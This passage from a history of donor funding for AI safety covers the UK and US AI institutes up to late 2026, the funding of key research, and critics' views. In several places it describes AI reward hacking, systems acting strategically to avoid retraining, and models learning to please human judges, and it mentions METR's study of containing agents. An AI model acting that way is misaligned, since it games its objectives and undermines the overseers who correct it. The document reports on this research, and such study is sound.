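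This route is the best documented because the governments themselves published the names. It supports Open Philanthropy's 2015 prediction that training people early would be useful once others saw the need. The taskforce could hire and consult people who had already spent years on its questions. Companies had also trained some of them, but an institute that relied only on companies would have had more trouble acting as a neutral evaluator.

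### Disputes over donor-paid staff

Civil servants at the taskforce had to follow government conflict-of-interest rules, and ministers answered to Parliament for their spending. In Washington, a donor still paid some of the people working on AI policy.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit started with Open Philanthropy's money, was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, several of whom worked on AI policy. Critics told him that the network was shifting attention from existing harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, to speculative disasters. They also feared that it would encourage the government to require licences for powerful models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could afford these licences more easily than smaller competitors.

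Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda for its fellows and did not direct their work. That may well be true, but a fellowship can still influence policy by choosing which people a senator's office gets for free.

Open Philanthropy had said publicly that it wanted influence. Muehlhauser's 2020 account for the organization lists "practice and influence" among the things it funds, so that governments and companies would adopt good ideas. Berger and Oehlsen later defended fellowships as a way to relieve a severe shortage of expertise and wrote that the work had to remain bipartisan.

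Congress had a shortage of AI experts, and technology companies noticed it too. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that Google, Microsoft and others were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows there. Without Horizon's fellows, some offices might have had an adviser paid by the industry, or none. Congress could avoid both outcomes by hiring more experts of its own.

That month Bordelon also reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biological risks, more than Congress would give the US institute for the following year. Its president was Jason Matheny, the Georgetown centre's first director. Some of the order's provisions, including the reporting rules for powerful models, resembled RAND's recommendations. RAND's spokesman confirmed that its staff had contributed and said that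 RAND's mission was to give policymakers research and recommendations.

In the work on Soviet nuclear weapons that Muehlhauser took as a model, a foundation-funded researcher had also helped write government policy. Ash Carter presented his foundation-funded report to Senators Nunn and Lugar at a meeting arranged by the president of the Carnegie foundation. He then stayed to draft the bill with their staff, according to a memoir that Open Philanthropy quotes. If that was a triumph of philanthropy, it is hard to condemn RAND's help with an executive order just because a donor had paid for RAND's research.

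Two differences favour the critics. Congress voted on the Nunn-Lugar bill, whereas Biden's order needed only his signature. Moskovitz and Tuna, whose money reached RAND through Open Philanthropy, also owned shares in Anthropic, one of the companies the order could affect. Both facts are good reasons for an official to disclose who paid for RAND's advice, though neither shows that the advice was bad.

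Matheny and Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist at the centre of *Politico*'s report, had also gained experience in public agencies before donors funded their work at RAND. Matheny had run IARPA, and Alstott had managed TrojAI there. Both then worked in Biden's White House.

On 14 December 2023, the House science committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four other members wrote to NIST about plans to give outside organisations research money for the new institute. *Politico* identified RAND as an intended recipient. They complained that NIST had not announced a competition or explained how it would choose recipients. They also doubted the quality of AI safety research, because they thought researchers too often cited work from their own field and went without criticism from outside experts. NIST answered that it was exploring a competitive process and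 had decided nothing.

The complaint about procedure was strong, because NSF had run an open competition in the same field only months earlier, with money from some of the same donors. The complaint about quality was too sweeping, because others can repeat some of the work, such as ARC Evals' tests. But Karnofsky himself had warned in 2016 of an "echo chamber", and the field, which was small and depended on a few donors, had done little to rule one out.

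### Could ChatGPT explain the institutes?

A simpler explanation for why governments acted in 2023, which doesn't involve the donors, is that ChatGPT showed millions of people what AI could do and ministers had to respond. Before then, governments had known about the argument for catastrophic risk for years and done little.

This account explains the timing very well. Neither the Oxford institute's papers nor Open Philanthropy's grants had produced a public testing body before ChatGPT's release. Within five months of that release, the British taskforce had its £100 million, and its first announcement was about growth and competitiveness. NIST was also an obvious home for an American institute whatever the donors did, because Congress had already ordered it to write a framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023.

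ChatGPT's release does less to explain what the institutes did, because governments responded to it in different ways. Italy's privacy regulator blocked it for several weeks, China wrote rules about what generative AI may produce, and the EU added obligations for general-purpose models to a law it was already negotiating. The British government could have responded by spending the whole £100 million on computers and pilot projects in hospitals, as the April announcement suggested. Between April and September it chose instead to test models for catastrophic abilities, and the people who showed it how came largely from AI companies and donor-funded groups.

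The public alarm was partly connected to the donors, who had supported the organisations behind both the pause letter and the statement on extinction. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made headlines without a grant when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. OpenAI, which had set off the alarm, also began with donors' money.

Even without the donors, both countries would most likely have set up some public body for testing AI within a few years, but it would probably have started later or concentrated more on reliability, fraud and discrimination. The strongest evidence for this is the change in the British taskforce over one summer, but that is a single case. Sunak's own interest and the companies' willingness to open their models to testing may have mattered as much as anything the donors had paid for.

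### The institutes in late 2026

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name from 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Name in late 2026 | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Yearly budget in late 2026 | About $80m | $10m |

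When the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyber-attacks, and would not work on bias or free speech. This brought the institute closer to the donors' priorities. That summer it opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners that included Anthropic and Amazon. The fund awarded grants by competition, like the programme Musk had paid for ten years earlier.

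The AI Security Institute remained in place after a change of government and has kept publishing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of its tests. In October 2026, the institute received an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The American body has fared worse. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration renamed the institute that June. By March 2026 its listed priorities were spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting AI systems and their deployment, with no mention of preventing a catastrophe (NIST, 2026). The latest name follows a September 2026 order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with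 "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre now describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

The US centre for AI safety has had trouble keeping a leader. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the government hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and the successor resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been filling in. The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Critics worry that political staff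 could soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it money and attention.

The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why the centre's reports on particular AI systems no longer appeared. However, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives its users.

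The centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget and a fortieth of what Coefficient Giving alone granted for AI safety in 2025. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, was one of the six members who signed the 2023 letter to NIST.

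## What the money achieved and whether it would have happened anyway

Donors helped train people the institutes later needed, but it is harder to judge how valuable the early research was, or whether somebody else would have paid for it. Four influential works give some idea: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2016 list of safety problems, a 2017 method for training AI on human judgements, and the first tests for dangerous capabilities. Their acknowledgements, their authors' employers and published grants show fairly well who paid for them. All four were successes, so they are weak evidence about the typical grant. In a 2017 review, Open Philanthropy placed only about a third of the Future of Life Institute's projects in its top two groups.

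### Who paid for four influential works

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history, traces *Superintelligence* to 2009. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011 and published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

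James Martin's school at Oxford gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000 to the second grant. From 2005 to 2016 the school supplied 60 per cent of the institute's funding, while the insurer Amlin and private donors supplied 20 per cent each. These shares seem to leave out public research grants. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave their money only after the book was published.

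Bostrom had been writing about existential risk since at least 2002, so he would probably have written something about AI anyway. But the institute's early experience suggests that he would have had less time for it without Martin's money. The institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, and its researchers did the required work while trying to keep time for the questions they cared about. One of them complained that a shortage of private money forced them "to chase academic funding pots". The €2 million European grant for work on catastrophic threats came a year after the book was published. Martin's money may well have brought the book forward by several years.

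The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of research, reports that the book sold more than 250,000 copies and that Open Philanthropy said Bostrom's work had directly informed its decisions. A university has an incentive to exaggerate in such a document, but Karnofsky himself also says the book's reception played a large part in changing his mind. If so, part of a £2.5 million grant helped bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, probably the best return on any gift in the field.

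Companies paid for more of the next work. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that researchers could study in existing machine-learning systems, using an imaginary cleaning robot as their example:

- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because going round it would take longer.
- *Reward hacking.* It earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
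- *Scalable oversight.* It cannot ask people about every object, but must learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones.
- *Safe exploration.* It tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- *Distributional shift.* It learns to clean an office, then does something dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors. Three worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, while Steinhardt was at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Christiano had a $50,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute and did a smaller part of his work for OpenAI and Theiss Research. Google therefore probably paid the largest share of the salaries. But four of the six also advised Open Philanthropy, and the paper thanks Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey for helpful discussions, so the donors and people close to them seem to have contributed more to the ideas than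 to the salaries.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train a system towards a goal that is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula, such as a good backflip. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. One neural network learned to score the robot's behaviour in a way that matched the person's choices, while another learned to control the robot so that it scored highly. The person then judged new clips, and both networks kept learning.

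If the first network gives clips A and B total scores of R_A and R_B, it predicts the person's choice as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

If the network scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts about a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers A. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the network to give that choice a higher probability. The robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the system the true reward. Video games were harder, and the system trained on human judgements never beat the first level of Qbert.

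Donors funded much of OpenAI's part of the work, although they had not given the money for this project, and Google paid for DeepMind's part. OpenAI was then a non-profit that relied on gifts, including Musk's, and Open Philanthropy had recommended its $30 million grant to OpenAI three months before the paper. The work looks like company research because the acknowledgements thank OpenAI and DeepMind and name no donor.

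The basic idea also predated either company's safety work. Christiano and colleagues write that they followed the same approach as academic papers from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work with modern deep learning. They estimate that the computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25 and 5,000 human judgements about $36. The engineers cost far more, but a good university laboratory could probably have done something similar within a year or two.

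Donors can most clearly claim credit for the tests for dangerous capabilities. METR says in an announcement excerpted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR* that Christiano's Alignment Research Center hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and then developed the testing group. Tallinn gave the centre $2,179,000 that year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*. Open Philanthropy lists two grants, of $265,000 and $1,250,000. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* dates the second to the month FTX went bankrupt. That grant equalled the amount the centre had received from FTX and planned to return, which may not be a coincidence.

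Companies still had to provide the models. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses their models extensively for free. It probably could not do its work without that access, so its independence depends partly on the companies' goodwill.

| Work | Donor money | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Martin's school and private donors | Amlin and public grants, for other work at the institute |
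| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Future of Life Institute grant to Christiano; gifts to OpenAI | Google |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | Gifts to OpenAI | Google, through DeepMind |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities (2022–2023) | Tallinn and Open Philanthropy | Free use of companies' models |

### Researchers who changed employers

Donor-funded and company-funded work are also hard to separate because the same people did both. According to Filan (2021), Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017, went to OpenAI and eventually ran its language-model alignment team. He then returned to donor-funded work at the Alignment Research Center.

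*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing both whether a model could do serious harm and whether it would be inclined to. Ten of the 21 authors were at Google DeepMind, including Allan Dafoe and Sebastian Farquhar. Dafoe had won a Future of Life Institute grant in 2018 and built up the governance group at Bostrom's institute, and Farquhar had counted the field's spending in 2017. Christiano was another author.

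Farquhar's AI Impacts post reports that several key researchers left MIRI, the Oxford institute and other organisations for DeepMind and OpenAI. These moves inflated his spending figures, but he allowed that a researcher might really be ten times as valuable at DeepMind. Donors had in effect paid to train staff for some of the richest companies in the world. That was a poor use of charity if the companies would have trained these researchers anyway, but a very good one if nobody else would have brought safety into the companies.

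### How well the early bets aimed

In 2014 nearly all the money went to two institutes, MIRI and one at Oxford. According to AI Impacts, the Oxford institute worked mainly on broad strategy, and MIRI's technical agenda gave little emphasis to deep learning. Two years later Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. Giving deep learning so little attention was a serious oversight, because it later produced nearly all the systems that people now worry about.

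MIRI started new lines of research in 2017 and kept most of the results private. *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" on them and said that MIRI's research leaders were starting to look for more promising paths. Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $7.7 million earlier that year.

That verdict was about the 2017 programme. MIRI had also continued some of its older mathematical work on agent foundations, which some of its staff still consider a success because its concepts spread to other researchers. But neither programme has produced a standard method for making current AI systems safe.

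MIRI identified a real problem long before anyone could observe it, but its mathematics did not solve it. MIRI's 2015 grant funded work on AI systems that would not resist their programmers' attempts to change their goals. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen reported that existing systems had behaved strategically to avoid being retrained.

The work closest to real systems has remained the most relevant. Berger and Oehlsen also list reward hacking among the observed faults of current models, and scalable oversight among the research they still want to fund. Companies train their chatbots with descendants of the 2017 method. In late 2026 METR was still testing AI agents and had begun to study whether people could detect and contain agents that did things nobody intended. It had removed finding new cybersecurity flaws from its list of possible future AI abilities because AI could already do it.

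These lines of work have lasted, but they are not solutions. Training on human preferences rewards a system for what looks good to the person judging it, so a capable system might learn to please that person without doing what they want. Christiano and colleagues saw a crude version of this problem when they stopped collecting new judgements during training. In the game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

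Administrative problems also limited what some grants achieved. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Bostrom's institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Sandberg writes that much of it remained unspent because the faculty could not handle the hiring and later froze it. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. The institute closed in April 2024. The donors had overestimated how much money one institute could use, but they did not lose everything they had paid for, because many of its former staff had already moved to other organisations.

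### Additionality as time gained

Even without the donors, somebody would eventually have studied how to control advanced AI. The donors' contribution is easier to judge by how much earlier the work began and how much difference the earlier start made.

The field's spending roughly doubled each year between 2014 and 2016. Suppose that spending had kept doubling and that, without the early donors, the field would have started two years later at the same size.

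| Year | Field starts in 2014 | Field starts in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | – |
| 2015 | $3.5m | – |
| 2016 | $7m | $1.75m |
| 2017 | $14m | $3.5m |
| 2018 | $28m | $7m |
| 2019 | $56m | $14m |
| 2020 | $112m | $28m |

From 2016 on, the early field is always 2² = 4 times as large as the later one, because spending doubles each year and the early field has a two-year head start. In general, if spending grows by a factor of *g* each year, a head start of *k* years makes a field *g*^*k* times as large at any later date.

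This attractive argument for early giving depends on strong assumptions. Both fields must start at the same size and grow at the same rate. Growth must also come from inside the field, as when each year's researchers train the next year's. If outside events, such as a famous book or a sudden advance in AI, cause the growth, a field that started in 2016 might grow much faster and catch up. The model also equates spending with useful research.

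Actual growth soon slowed. The table gives $112 million for 2020, more than twice the top of Toby Ord's range for that year. Growth averaged about 50 per cent a year from 2016 to 2023, and at that rate a two-year head start makes the field 1.5² = 2.25 times as large.

The gain from donations can also disappear. Suppose that in 2019 companies find that their own systems are becoming dangerous and decide that the world needs $100 million of safety research a year. If they fund whatever part of that donors do not, donations don't increase the total.

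| 2019 | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | $56m | $14m |
| Companies | $44m | $86m |
| Total | $100m | $100m |

The fourfold advantage disappears in a single year. The only remaining head start is the work done before 2019, which cost $54.25 million in one case and $12.25 million in the other, so the early donors paid for $42 million of additional research. They gained almost nothing if that research was on the wrong kind of AI, but they may have gained a great deal if it trained the people whom the companies then needed to hire, because companies cannot hire for experience that nobody has. In a milder version, the companies add a fixed $100 million to whatever donors spend, which brings the totals to $156 million and $114 million and makes the early field only 1.37 times as large.

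The real companies' decisions depended partly on the donors. Some of their safety researchers came from donor-funded groups, and advisers to the largest donor wrote much of the 2016 agenda. But Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the 2017 paper, and DeepMind would very likely have done some safety research without any grants. The actual effect was probably closer to the milder version than to the fourfold gain.

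The same reasoning applies to the charge that donors sped up AI. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a version of the 2017 method, and commenters on the post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed about ChatGPT's effect. One guessed that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Another replied that people would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. If that reply is right, it is also a reason to be cautious about crediting the 2017 paper with many years of progress in safety.

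Starting work slightly earlier can matter when a decision has a fixed date. The Alignment Research Center began work on its tests in 2022, perhaps only a year or two before somebody else would have. But the British taskforce had to find experts before the Bletchley summit in 2023, and if the work had started two years later, the taskforce would have had no such group to consult. The doubling model doesn't account for this because it gives every year equal weight.

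### Donors and the definition of the problem

Several scholars do not accept the donors' view of what needed doing, which we have used so far in this section. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that the field grew out of a close community shaped by effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and government bring the community's assumptions with them.

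Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), object to letting technologists alone decide which risks count. They want researchers to study AI together with the people and institutions that use it, because a system that obeys its owner perfectly can still give that owner too much power.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they say grew out of eugenics. They think an all-purpose system is impossible to test properly, and want engineers to build systems with limited, well-defined uses. If they are right, funding work to make AGI safe helps to legitimise a project nobody should pursue.

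*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes a related criticism of one of the field's founding documents. It matches three of the problems in the 2016 paper to real cases and looks for what the original categories miss. One obvious limit is that the 2016 paper defines an accident by what the designer intended. If a landlord orders a program that turns away applicants from poor districts, and it works as planned, the harm to those applicants doesn't count as an accident.

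The history of the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" supports the critics' claim about who defined the problem. Amodei and Steinhardt had already suggested research topics to Open Philanthropy a year earlier, so the same few people could describe the problem, recommend grants to study it and judge the results. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the main arguments before Open Philanthropy existed and persuaded the donors, so the donors were not imposing their own ideas on reluctant researchers. The donors' money then gave one group's definition of the problem an advantage over others.

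The critics also claim that this drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, and there is some evidence for it. Berger and Oehlsen write that they often find proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms "overly restrictive", and are typically sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks. Because Open Philanthropy was paying for policy research and fellowships, this preference could influence which laws got expert support. In 2025 the British government excluded bias from its institute's work, which also shows how a public body can adopt a narrow definition of safety, although the institute had already been concentrating on severe risks.

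Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found evidence against the distraction argument in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but officials with few posts to fill and committees with little time may still have to choose between the two subjects.

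Research on present harms has not obviously shrunk either. The Georgetown count of safety papers, which included work on fairness, more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. It might have risen faster without the competition, but nobody has shown that it would have. The early donors also funded some research on present harms. According to Sandberg, the Martin grant that supported Bostrom's institute while he was finishing *Superintelligence* also paid for a programme that produced a well-known estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs.

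Defenders add that supporting work on AI risk need not come at the expense of work on present harms. Without AI risk, Moskovitz and Tuna would probably have spent more on Open Philanthropy's other causes, such as global health, and not on algorithmic bias. Amodei and colleagues expressly supported research on privacy and fairness, and some technical work helps with both present harms and future risks. For example, a system that can detect when its predictions are unreliable is useful in a hospital today.

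This answer is convincing about money but less so about influence. A grant to MIRI did not necessarily take money away from a researcher who studied discrimination. But the donors gave people with one view of AI's dangers salaries, fellowships and government contacts that people with other views often lacked.

### What a single case can show

AI risk is a natural but biased test of the claim that philanthropy pioneers neglected fields. People study its donors because the subject became important. If a hundred donors had each backed an obscure subject in 2005 and only three subjects had succeeded, a history of those three would make early donors in general look wise.

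The other interests of the early donors and researchers give a slightly fairer sample of their judgement. Thiel also promoted independent cities at sea, which governments have not taken up as they have AI safety. Bostrom's institute spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, then moved on when the field's likely impact began to look minor. In 2007 it also held a workshop on *whole brain emulation*, copying a human mind into a computer, which Sandberg says has remained a small and specialised field. Some of these choices may yet prove farsighted, but the donors and researchers did not always recognise what would matter.

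We also learn little from this case about the long-lived foundations in Reich's argument. None of the 12 contributors that MIRI lists as giving at least $500,000 is an old foundation with an endowment. Nine are individuals, five of whom made their names or fortunes in cryptocurrency. The other three are Open Philanthropy, the Thiel Foundation and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which passed on money from living donors such as Tallinn. These donors were quick and tolerant of strange ideas, but many had become rich recently, and such money can disappear suddenly, as it did at FTX.

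The Leverhulme Trust is the main exception. When it awarded its £10 million in 2015, Bostrom was still calling the subject a "fledgling field", in the University of Oxford's *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'*. But the grant came ten years after Martin's gift and a year after *Superintelligence*, so the Trust, an endowed foundation, helped the field grow after individuals had made it respectable.

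Subjects that never found a funder are almost impossible to count, because they leave no grants, institutes or final reports. Farquhar noted in a 2017 AI Impacts post that, even within AI, near-term policy was attracting people but there was less work on AI's medium-term effects. The donors had strong views about the distant future and many others were already worried about the present, but fewer people argued for work on the years in between.
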